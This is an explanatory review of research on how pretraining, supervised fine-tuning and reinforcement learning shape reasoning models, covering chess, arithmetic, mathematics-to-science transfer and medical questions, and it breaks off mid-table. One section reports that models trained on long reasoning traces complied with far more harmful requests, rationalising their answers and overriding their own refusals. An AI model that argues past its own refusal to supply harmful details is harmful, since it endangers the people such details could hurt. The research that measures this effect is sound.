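The best overall fit after 750 training steps was α = 1.35. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, and the third is correct. Sharpening with this α changes them to 64.5%, 34.8% and 0.7%, so the correct move becomes even less likely. No power above 1 can make it more likely than either of the others. Reinforcement learning evidently did more than sharpen, because the fitted formula accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. When the researchers fitted a separate power to each position, it accounted for a median of about half.

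The training also had clear limits. Pass@1 rose much more than pass@16, which the researchers attribute to the model's growing confidence in wrong moves on hard puzzles. The traces covered more alternatives and better moves, but they did not get deeper. Even after 1,000 steps, few followed the solver's side of the solution through its first four moves, counting both players' moves.

### How pretraining affects the later gains

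The team compared 36 reinforcement learning runs, which started from models of four sizes with different amounts of pretraining. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, they described each run with a straight line:

pass@1 = level + slope × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The level is the score when C equals C_ref, and the slope is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

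More pretraining raised both the level and the slope. Models with lower loss at the end of pretraining had a higher level, with a rank correlation of −0.99 (−1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly reversed). Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raised the slope by roughly 0.017, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 1.7 percentage points more than it would have otherwise. Larger models also improved faster, but size had less effect than the number of tokens.

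One likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle when all its attempts fail, and a better pretrained model fails every attempt on fewer puzzles. General language models show the same dependence on pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that they stay far below expert level at chess even after reinforcement learning, apparently because they understand the game too poorly.

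The formula's predictions for runs left out of the fit were typically off by about two percentage points. When the team left out every run of the largest model, with 680 million weights, the error rose to 4.8 points, so predictions for still larger models may be less reliable. The trend also can't stay a straight line indefinitely, because the share of puzzles solved can't exceed 100%. The strongest models already solved nearly all of the easiest puzzles, which made their slopes on those puzzles misleadingly small.

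### Dividing a fixed budget

Reinforcement learning uses compute that a developer could otherwise use for pretraining. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token. Reinforcement learning takes about ten: two to generate the attempt, two to compare it with the reference model and six to update the weights.

For the model with 20 million weights, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a budget large enough for a billion tokens of pretraining, a 5% share covers 30 million tokens of reinforcement learning and a 32% share covers 192 million. When compute is limited, it is better used to train the model on more games first. Once the model has learned the basics, additional games lower the loss by smaller amounts, and practice on puzzles becomes a better use of compute.

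A developer with a larger budget can also choose a larger model. The fitted formula puts the best share at about 20% when a 50-million-weight model is the best choice, and about 28% when a 680-million-weight model is. Small departures from the best share change the predicted score little. All these figures maximise pass@1. Pass@16 depends more on pretraining, so a developer who can check several attempts should probably put more of the budget into pretraining.

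### The check on mathematical text

The researchers repeated the test with a model of about a billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. They took 14 checkpoints, saved from 10 billion tokens of training onwards, fine-tuned each on about 860,000 worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again tended to reach higher final scores, and those trained on more tokens tended to improve faster.

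This is useful support, but it isn't another case of a model trained only on its own field. Mathematical text, itself full of ordinary English, made up 70% of the mixture, and the rest came from a broader collection. The experiment also used only one model size, so the loss fell whenever the number of tokens rose, and the effect of lower loss cannot be separated from the effect of more tokens.

### Arithmetic from scratch

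Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran a stricter test outside chess in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems with step-by-step solutions. Each problem needed two to ten operations, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

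Within that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems given 128 attempts. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had never trained on. This suggests that the chess models might have gained more at pass@16 from harder puzzles.

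Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply its arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. During pretraining, the new setting appeared only in problems with two operations. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning in both settings did not teach the model to transfer its arithmetic. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in the new setting. That 1% amounted to 100 million tokens, more than many specialised collections contain.

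Finally, they compared reinforcement learning with further next-token training on worked problems of 11 to 14 operations, using a fixed computing budget. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length, but spending 80% worked better on longer ones. Combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longer problems, so written solutions still helped when the model could practise with a checker.

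The variety of the traces matters too. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this on arithmetic with relabelled numbers, but it fine-tuned a general Qwen model, so it is not evidence about training from scratch. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others for the unknown starting number. One model learned to work forwards through the operations, one learned to work backwards, and one was trained on a random mixture of both. All three scored about 80% after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the first two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third exceeded 95% by learning which method suited which problem. None of the models developed a new method. A model trained only on domain data would have even fewer other methods to use if its traces left one out.

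### Where chess is a poor guide

A chess record contains everything that determines the legal moves and their consequences. The rules never change, an engine can evaluate any position, and each puzzle in the study has one accepted solution. The researchers caution that reasoning in chess is not entangled with world knowledge or language fluency, and they warn against reading their figures as predictions for language models.

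A hospital that tried to build traces in the same way would have nothing like Stockfish to pick the best treatment. A medical model could propose several treatments for a patient and continue each case, and a program could merge the results into a tree, but the patient's record shows what happened under only one treatment. Higher pass@16 would also be of limited use, since a doctor given sixteen different recommendations would still have to find out which one is right.

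Parts of medicine have exact answers, such as the clearance in the dosing problem, and a small model might well learn that calculation from traces, as the arithmetic models did. But it could not work out the drug's threshold from the patient's age, weight and creatinine, however long it searched. Chess is different because a player with enough time could work out the best move from the rules alone.

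## Does reasoning learned in one field carry over to another?

Reasoning learned in one field can carry over to another. A general model trained only on mathematical traces can get much better at graduate-level science questions and at programming. But the result depends on the model, the traces and the length of training, and there is much less evidence of such gains in fields such as medicine or law.

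The question matters in practice because mathematical reasoning traces are easy to produce. Thousands of problems come with known answers, and a program can check the results. If the skill transferred fully, a hospital could use mathematics to teach its model to reason and supply only the medical facts.

### The claim that SFT memorises

Much of the debate goes back to the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-weight Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, navigating city streets, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

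Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computing. These are the scores under the changed rules, in per cent, for the text-only versions of the tasks:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the permitted answers are "left" and "right" will get almost every step wrong, which probably explains the 1.3%. The equivalent in the dosing problem would be a model that still halves the dose below 60 mL/min after the prompt gives a new threshold of 45.

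The slogan overstates the results. Reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points in the card game, and part of its benefit came from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The gain under the new rule was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning also failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, because the untuned model's output was so rambling that the checker could find no answer to reward.

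### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each of more than 20 published reasoning models with the model it was built from. The tests fell into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and a healthcare exam), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following formatting instructions.

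Their transferability index compares the gains in one of the other groups with the gains in mathematics:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics

A negative index means that the model got worse at other tasks as it got better at mathematics. In the detailed comparison, all nine models trained by SFT had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. But all six reinforcement learning models had started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models had started from instruction-tuned models, which already handled everyday requests well and so had more room to get worse.

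To remove such differences, the researchers trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from long traces written by a larger Qwen model, after a filter had removed those with wrong answers. Another learned from the same teacher's answers with its thinking mode switched off. A third practised with GRPO and earned a reward for each correct answer. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

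| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT with long traces | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without long traces | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(These are averages of the individual test scores, because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them.)

Reinforcement learning did better in every group. On the non-reasoning tasks, its index was +29.3, compared with −41.2 for SFT with long traces. However, two features of the tests probably exaggerate the difference.

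Answer format may explain some of the low scores. HaluEval, one of the non-reasoning tests, tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. The copy trained on long traces scored 2.3%, probably because it failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read. Its fall from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, is more convincing evidence of a real decline.

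The other is the index itself, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. The base model scored only 10.7% on the planning test, and every kind of training raised this to more than 65%. Applying the formula to the paper's own scores gives an index for other reasoning of about 86 for SFT with long traces and 84 for reinforcement learning, although the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6. Without the planning test, the calculated values would be about 0 and 15. Reinforcement learning therefore did have an advantage outside mathematics in this experiment, but it came largely from programming, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6% and SFT with long traces lowered it to 21.9%.

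### How far the models drifted

To look for an explanation, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training had changed the model. They ran the same questions through a model before and after training and recorded its internal activity at every layer. They reduced that activity to its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average had moved.

On mathematics questions, the average moved by 19.2 units after SFT with long traces and by 8.5 after reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning questions, where the two copies' scores differed most, it moved by 38.2 units after SFT and 36.9 after reinforcement learning. These shifts are too similar to explain the gap between the copies' average scores, which were 21.1% after SFT and 53.2% after reinforcement learning.

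The changes in the models' output fit the explanation better. The researchers compared next-token probabilities before and after training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the probabilities from the two versions of the model, and the divergence is zero if they agree completely. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after SFT without long traces.

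In one example, the models had to write an email resigning from a job. The researchers counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, and found 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's response and 158 in that of the model trained on long traces. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm", which are no help in a resignation email. (Longer responses contain more tokens that can shift, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.)

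Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, which should require smaller changes than imitating text from another source. But the SFT run also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so some of the extra drift may come from larger training steps.

### Training for longer

The SFT copies were trained for only one and a half passes over their data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team centred on the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that this was too short. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again using long traces from a larger Qwen model and keeping only those with correct answers.

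One pass through the data gave similar results to before. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 77.8% to 90.5%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%, and the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. This model scored 76.0% on HaluEval, which supports the suspicion that the earlier 2.3% was due to a formatting problem.

The team then trained for eight passes, or 640 updates, and repeated the run with three random seeds. The averages were as follows, with LiveCodeBench as the programming test:

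| Updates | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

All four scores dipped and then recovered to above their starting level. The response lengths in the last column probably explain the dip. The model had learned to think for longer but not yet when to stop, and the tests cut responses off at 32,768 tokens. When the average response reached 23,300 tokens, many must have been cut off before the model gave an answer.

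One geometry problem illustrates the change. After 40 updates, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly wrote that it couldn't solve it, and used up its tokens without trying a simpler method. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, got a different result with a second method, and then found and corrected the faulty step.

The pattern also appeared with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with a constant learning rate. Training on programming traces raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 62.5%, almost as high as training on mathematical ones did. But training can go on too long. When the learning rate was doubled and held constant for 16 passes, the GPQA score ended at 49.7% and the programming score ended at 30.9%, below where it had started.

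These results show that SFT can transfer, but not that it transfers better than reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and it reached only 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. But their GRPO model solved just 19.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the one Huan and colleagues trained from the same base model had solved 55.7%. Ren and colleagues' reinforcement learning was probably as far from its best as Huan and colleagues' SFT.

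Other work still finds good transfer from reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* reports it for GRPO with two smaller Qwen models and five training sets from different fields. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assumes that RL has this advantage over SFT. It looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

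### What a number game can teach

To find out what carries over, Ren and colleagues varied the training data. One set paired the mathematics problems with full traces. Another had the same problems and the same final worked solutions, but without the exploratory thinking that came first. A third consisted of full traces for Countdown, the number game described earlier. The last returned to the mathematics problems but used human-written solutions, which were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. Qwen3-14B scored as follows, in per cent:

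| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 63.3 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without them | 48.3 | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Number game with long traces | 53.0 | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Human-written solutions | 38.4 | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

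MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. The paper gives the untrained model's GPQA score as 44.1% here and 41.8% elsewhere. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the score of the copy trained without long traces moved between 48.0% and 51.7% late in training, so differences of three or four points mean little. The 15-point gap between mathematics with and without long traces is much too large to dismiss as noise.

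The number game is the most informative case because its traces contain no physics, chemistry or biology, and no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. They demonstrate trying a combination, seeing that it misses the target, and going back to try another. The model must already have had the scientific knowledge behind its nine-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, and training on the traces changed how it used that knowledge. In the dosing problem, such training might teach a model to check whether it had swapped the patient's age and weight.

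The content of the training data still matters. Training on mathematical traces raised GPQA-Diamond scores by ten points more than training on the game did, and on MMLU-Pro even the plain mathematical solutions did better than the game. The experiment also does not separate the effect of good procedure from that of length. After training on the game, the model's responses to science questions grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 4,000. Training on equally long traces without any checking or revision would show how much the extra length contributes.

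There is similar evidence from narrower fields. *D-COT* (2026) trained small models to reason about cybersecurity incidents and supply chains. Their scores on science questions and MMLU-Pro improved, even though the training data had almost nothing in common with the science questions. The paper attributes the improvement to the structure of the reasoning. The gains in science from annotated court opinions, described earlier, also suggest that reasoning carries over between fields.

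### Which traces, and how often?

Training on the human-written solutions lowered four of the five scores in the table by several points or more. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, which is plausible, since some lacked steps. But the other solutions came from a Qwen model, so their wording would have been more familiar to a Qwen student model. Karan and colleagues had found that unfamiliar wording can itself cause forgetting, so poor quality may not be the whole explanation.

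Reasoning traces can transfer poorly even when their final answers have been checked. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared traces from two strong teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the DeepSeek traces had a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning tests. Removing the traces that kept branching into new approaches raised the average on five tests by 3.6%. Some switching between approaches evidently helps, but students can also learn to switch too often.

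Repetition also helped. Using 640 updates with small batches of 32 examples, Ren and colleagues trained on either about 2,500 problems eight times each or all 20,480 once. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 59.9% with the smaller set and 46.8% with the larger one. Training on the full set eight times, with larger batches and therefore far more computing, gave 63.3%. But Baek and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on raw specialised text began to overfit after about five passes. If the result for mathematics holds in medicine, a hospital with a few thousand carefully checked cases might do better to repeat them than to add many more and train on each only once.

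### The strength of the starting model

The same data had very different effects on smaller models. These are the scores on GPQA-Diamond for four sizes of Qwen3, in per cent:

| Model's weights | Before | Mathematics with long traces | Mathematics without them | Number game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.3 | 9.4 | 27.1 | 18.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.6 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| 8 billion | 39.7 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 41.6 |
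| 14 billion | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |

The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The two smallest models started well below that, presumably because they often failed to give a usable answer, and much of the 4-billion-weight model's improvement may come from learning to give one. For that model, it made no difference to the science score whether the training data contained long traces, or whether it contained mathematics or the game. Long traces had a clear advantage only at 14 billion weights.

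The smallest model ended up worse than before. Its responses to the science questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training, so many must have reached the limit. On a problem about prime numbers, it found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without reaching a conclusion. Other small students had similar trouble with long traces. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test, which is slightly too harsh, because its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

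The number of weights only roughly predicts how much a model gains, because a procedure for searching and checking is of little use to a model that doesn't know enough to recognise a promising step. InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, is larger than any of these Qwen models but was weaker at mathematics to begin with. Training on the number game raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while the 8-billion-weight Qwen model went from 76.8% to 87.6%.

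### The effect on refusals

Training on long traces also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade each response from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as full compliance. The 14-billion-parameter base model complied with 20.0% of the requests. It complied with 23.3% after training on mathematics without long traces, and with 53.7% after training on mathematics with them.

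None of the mathematics problems concerned harmful requests. The base model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on the traces, it tended to begin with warnings, justify answering on the grounds that the request might be educational, and then provide the harmful details. A phrase-matching program found such self-justification in 67.3% of the responses, compared with 31.0% after training without traces and 6.3% before any training. Longer responses give the program more text to match, so it may somewhat exaggerate the difference.

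Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist in the face of obstacles and now treated its own refusal as one. Their comparison is strong evidence that the traces caused most of the change, because the problems and final solutions were identical, but it can't show whether persistence, length or some other feature of the traces was responsible. They also used base models without the usual safety training, so a developer who starts from a safety-trained model may see a different effect. Even so, a team that trains a medical model only on mathematics would need to recheck how it responds to requests for a lethal dose.

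### From broad models to narrow ones

None of these experiments started from a domain-specific model. The Qwen models had broad pretraining, and most of the tests covered science, programming or general knowledge. MMLU-Pro includes questions on law and health, but Ren and colleagues report only its overall score. On the one healthcare exam Huan and colleagues used, SFT with long traces lowered the score from 37.6% to 34.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.2%. Both changes were small compared with those in mathematics.

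Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested more directly whether reinforcement learning in one field helps in law, finance and medicine. They compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model with seven billion weights gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while a small mathematics model gained a little in both.

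The published models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy questions. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming and vice versa, but neither helped in knowledge-heavy fields. Training on knowledge-heavy questions somewhat improved performance in both mathematics and programming.

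The researchers attribute this to the structure of the problems. Mathematics and programming follow precise logical steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require the model to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence. If they are right, practice in mathematics should help with the arithmetic in the dosing problem more than with deciding whether kidney function is relevant. But the copies had only 1.5 billion weights, and another model used as a check had three billion. Ren and colleagues found little transfer even to science in models of such sizes, so stronger models might do better. The models may also have lacked the necessary facts, in which case better reasoning could not have helped.

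Whether reasoning carries over probably depends on the kind of domain-specific model. The chess models can't learn from Countdown traces because their vocabulary covers only moves. A medical model that has kept most of its parent's general abilities is much closer to the Qwen models and could well benefit from mathematical traces. One that has lost those abilities may respond as weakly as InternLM did to Countdown.

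Researchers could test this by training a medical model and the general model it was built from on the same number-game traces, then giving both medical problems that state all the necessary facts. If the general model improves much more than the medical model, the medical training probably damaged abilities that the traces depend on.

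## How can missing knowledge be told apart from missing reasoning?

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it mishandles the steps. The most direct way to tell which is to put the relevant facts in the prompt and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, it could already carry out the steps, and training on more worked solutions may be the wrong remedy.

### How one weak step limits the rest

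To solve the dosing problem, a model has to recall the Cockcroft–Gault formula, put the patient's numbers in the right places, do the arithmetic and apply the right threshold. Suppose it succeeds at these four steps with chances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. The chance that it gets everything right is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.62

Changing only the first number gives very different results:

| Chance of recalling the formula | Other steps unchanged | Other steps perfect |
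|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 30% |
| 1 (formula supplied) | 77% | 100% |

If the model recalls the formula 30% of the time, supplying the formula raises its success rate by 54 percentage points, while perfecting every other step raises it by only seven.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real errors tend to occur together. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), which introduced about 1,000 clinical calculations based on patient notes, warns that its categories of error are not independent. If our model misplaces the numbers only in cases where it also has the wrong formula, it gets both steps right 80% of the time, not 72%.

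However, the product is exact if each step's chance of success is measured only on cases where all the earlier steps succeeded. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, call this conditional correctness. They removed faulty items from MedCalc-Bench, leaving 940 problems, and had a language model grade the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the original scoring, which was based only on the final number, and 43.6% when every step had to be right.

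The team also built a system that looks up the formula and does the arithmetic in computer code. Without the lookup, the share of correct formulas fell from 92.7% to 46.5%, and the share of problems solved fell from 64.7% to 25.6%. (The paper's text gives the 46.5% figure as 7.34%, which is the error rate with the lookup.) If removing the lookup had affected only the choice of formula, the system would still have solved about 32% of the problems. It evidently did worse on the later steps too, perhaps because the material it looked up also described the task.

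### The Knowledge Index and information gain

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) proposes two scores for a reasoning trace, one for its facts and one for its progress towards the answer. GPT-4o first splits the trace into steps. For each step, it turns the medical claim into a question, finds relevant passages in medical textbooks and judges whether the claim agrees with them. With t steps, the Knowledge Index is

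KI = (1/t) × Σ consistent(step)

where a step counts as 1 if it agrees with the textbooks and 0 if it doesn't. If a dosing trace makes three medical claims and gets only the threshold wrong, it scores 67%, although that one error may be enough to give the wrong dose.

For the second score, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B estimates the probability of the correct answer after each step. The researchers convert this to perplexity (PPL), which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability. The information gain is the average fall in perplexity:

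information gain = (1/t) × Σ (PPL before the step − PPL after it)

Suppose the probability of "Halve" is 0.25 before the trace, 0.5 after the model calculates the clearance and 0.8 after it compares the result with 60. The perplexity falls from 4 to 2 to 1.25, so the information gain is (4 − 1.25) / 2 = 1.375.

The intermediate values cancel out, so the score is the total fall in perplexity divided by the number of steps. If the model adds two harmless checks that leave the probability at 0.8, its score halves to 0.69. The score is also much more sensitive to changes in probability when the answer is unlikely. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% lowers the perplexity by 50, but raising it from 50% to 100% lowers it by only 1.

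The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical questions with written reasoning. Its Knowledge Index rose from 49.7 to 63.4, and its information gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adds knowledge but weakens reasoning. But they also observe that SFT added redundant steps, which would lower information gain even if the reasoning led just as reliably to the answer. The 0.22 figure also matches the average of only three of the five medical tests. The average over all five is 2.35, mostly because of MedMCQA.

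Reinforcement learning without SFT raised the Knowledge Index to 60.2, although it rewarded only correct answers and gave the model no medical text to learn from. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to avoid reasoning that contained false claims. If so, the index depends on which facts a model uses as well as how many it has stored.

The Knowledge Index tracked accuracy more closely than information gain did on four of the five tests. For the averages across tests, its correlation with accuracy was 0.998, about 0.3 higher than information gain's. However, these correlations are based on very few models. The four fine-tuned models in the main comparison give similar correlations (0.99 for the Knowledge Index and 0.70 for information gain), and they come from just two parent models. In such a small group, almost anything that one parent had more of would correlate with accuracy.

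### A comparison with a mathematical model

One of those parents was the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The other was a seven-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. After the same medical training, their average accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Starting model | After medical SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 60.0 |
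| R1-distilled Qwen | 38.1 | 31.5 |

The text of *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* gives the average as 54.1, but the individual scores average 60.0. The paper concludes that the distilled model's general reasoning ability did not transfer effectively to medicine.

This conclusion assumes that the two parents differ only in their reasoning training, and the paper describes them as sharing a backbone. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, lists the distilled model's base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-specialised version. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the two mathematics models it tested held up in logical reasoning and planning but did worse at other tasks. The distilled model may therefore have started with less usable medical knowledge, for reasons unrelated to the traces. Its Knowledge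 Index after SFT was 56.5, compared with 63.4 for the other parent, which fits this explanation.

A fair test would be to give Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same medical training without the R1 traces. If it also scored about 38%, the mathematical specialisation would be the cause of the low score. If it scored about 50%, the traces would be the cause.

### Longer thinking on medical questions

Reasoning traces did help when the student was an ordinary Qwen model and the traces were medical. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, started with 196,000 medical exam and research questions and kept the 37,000 or so that neither a small nor a medium-sized Qwen model could answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces for these, and about 23,000 led to the right answer. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on either 1,000 or all 23,000 of them. These are the average scores on ten sets of medical questions,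 in per cent:

| Model's weights | Prompted to write steps, no extra training | 1,000 traces | 23,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| 32 billion | 61.0 | 68.2 | not tested |

The researchers varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking. Accuracy rose with the limit until about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off. They also replaced the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "Wait", which forces the model to continue. This had improved results in mathematics, but here it helped little and sometimes made results worse. On a question about which artery blocks the ascent of a fused kidney, a model first gave the correct answer, but when forced to reconsider, it recalled something false and switched to a wrong answer.

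Huang and colleagues blame missing knowledge. In one case, the small model trained on 1,000 traces produced the longest reasoning but lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The other two models had this fact and solved the problem with fairly brief reasoning.

Each case is convincing on its own, but the plateau may have another cause. Most of the medical training traces were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, so the models had little practice at reasoning for longer. The mathematical traces in the earlier work ran from about 2,500 to over 15,000 tokens. The larger model's better results don't show that missing knowledge caused the plateau, since a larger model usually reasons better as well as knowing more.

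### Sorting the exam questions

Medical exams vary greatly in how much reasoning they require. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 test sets into knowledge-heavy questions (which mainly require recalling a fact) and reasoning-heavy questions (which require several steps). To do this, they trained a small classifier on MedXpertQA, whose questions experts had already labelled this way.

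On 100 questions held back from training, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time. A medical expert labelling the same questions agreed 79% of the time, so the distinction is somewhat subjective. Word count alone predicted the label with 72% accuracy, so the classifier may partly be measuring question length.

It put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning-heavy group. The next table gives that share for six of the tests, along with the scores that Huang and colleagues reported for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained by SFT and reinforcement learning:

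| Test | Questions | Reasoning-heavy | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% | 58.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% | 16.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 603 | 45.4% | 64.8% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% | 64.0% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% | 80.1% |

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 56.9% on the knowledge-heavy questions and 44.8% on the reasoning-heavy ones. General models also did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 77.0% on knowledge and 68.9% on reasoning. Thapa and colleagues take such gaps as a sign of weak reasoning.

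The mixture of tests could explain the whole gap, at least for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. MedXpertQA is by far its hardest test and supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question within every test, it would still score about 16 points lower on the reasoning-heavy group, based on its scores on ten of the 11 tests. That is more than the actual gap of 12 points. It would be better to compare the two kinds of question within each test.

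Sorting questions into reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy is more useful for finding out what reasoning traces improve. Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 23,000 m1 questions, once with the traces and once with the answers alone. The traces added 8.8 points on reasoning-heavy questions and 8.0 on knowledge-heavy ones. They may have contained useful facts or taught the model to recall facts it already had. Either way, a gain on knowledge-heavy questions doesn't prove that a model needed more specialised text. Traces from a different collection, MedReason, added nothing on knowledge-heavy questions and lowered the reasoning-heavy score by 3.2 points.

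### Starting from a wrong answer

Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a mistake. They began the model's response with a sentence that proposed a wrong option, expressed doubt about it and promised to think again. The model then had to continue. They averaged the results over three such openings:

| Model | Normal accuracy | With a misleading start |
|---|---|---|
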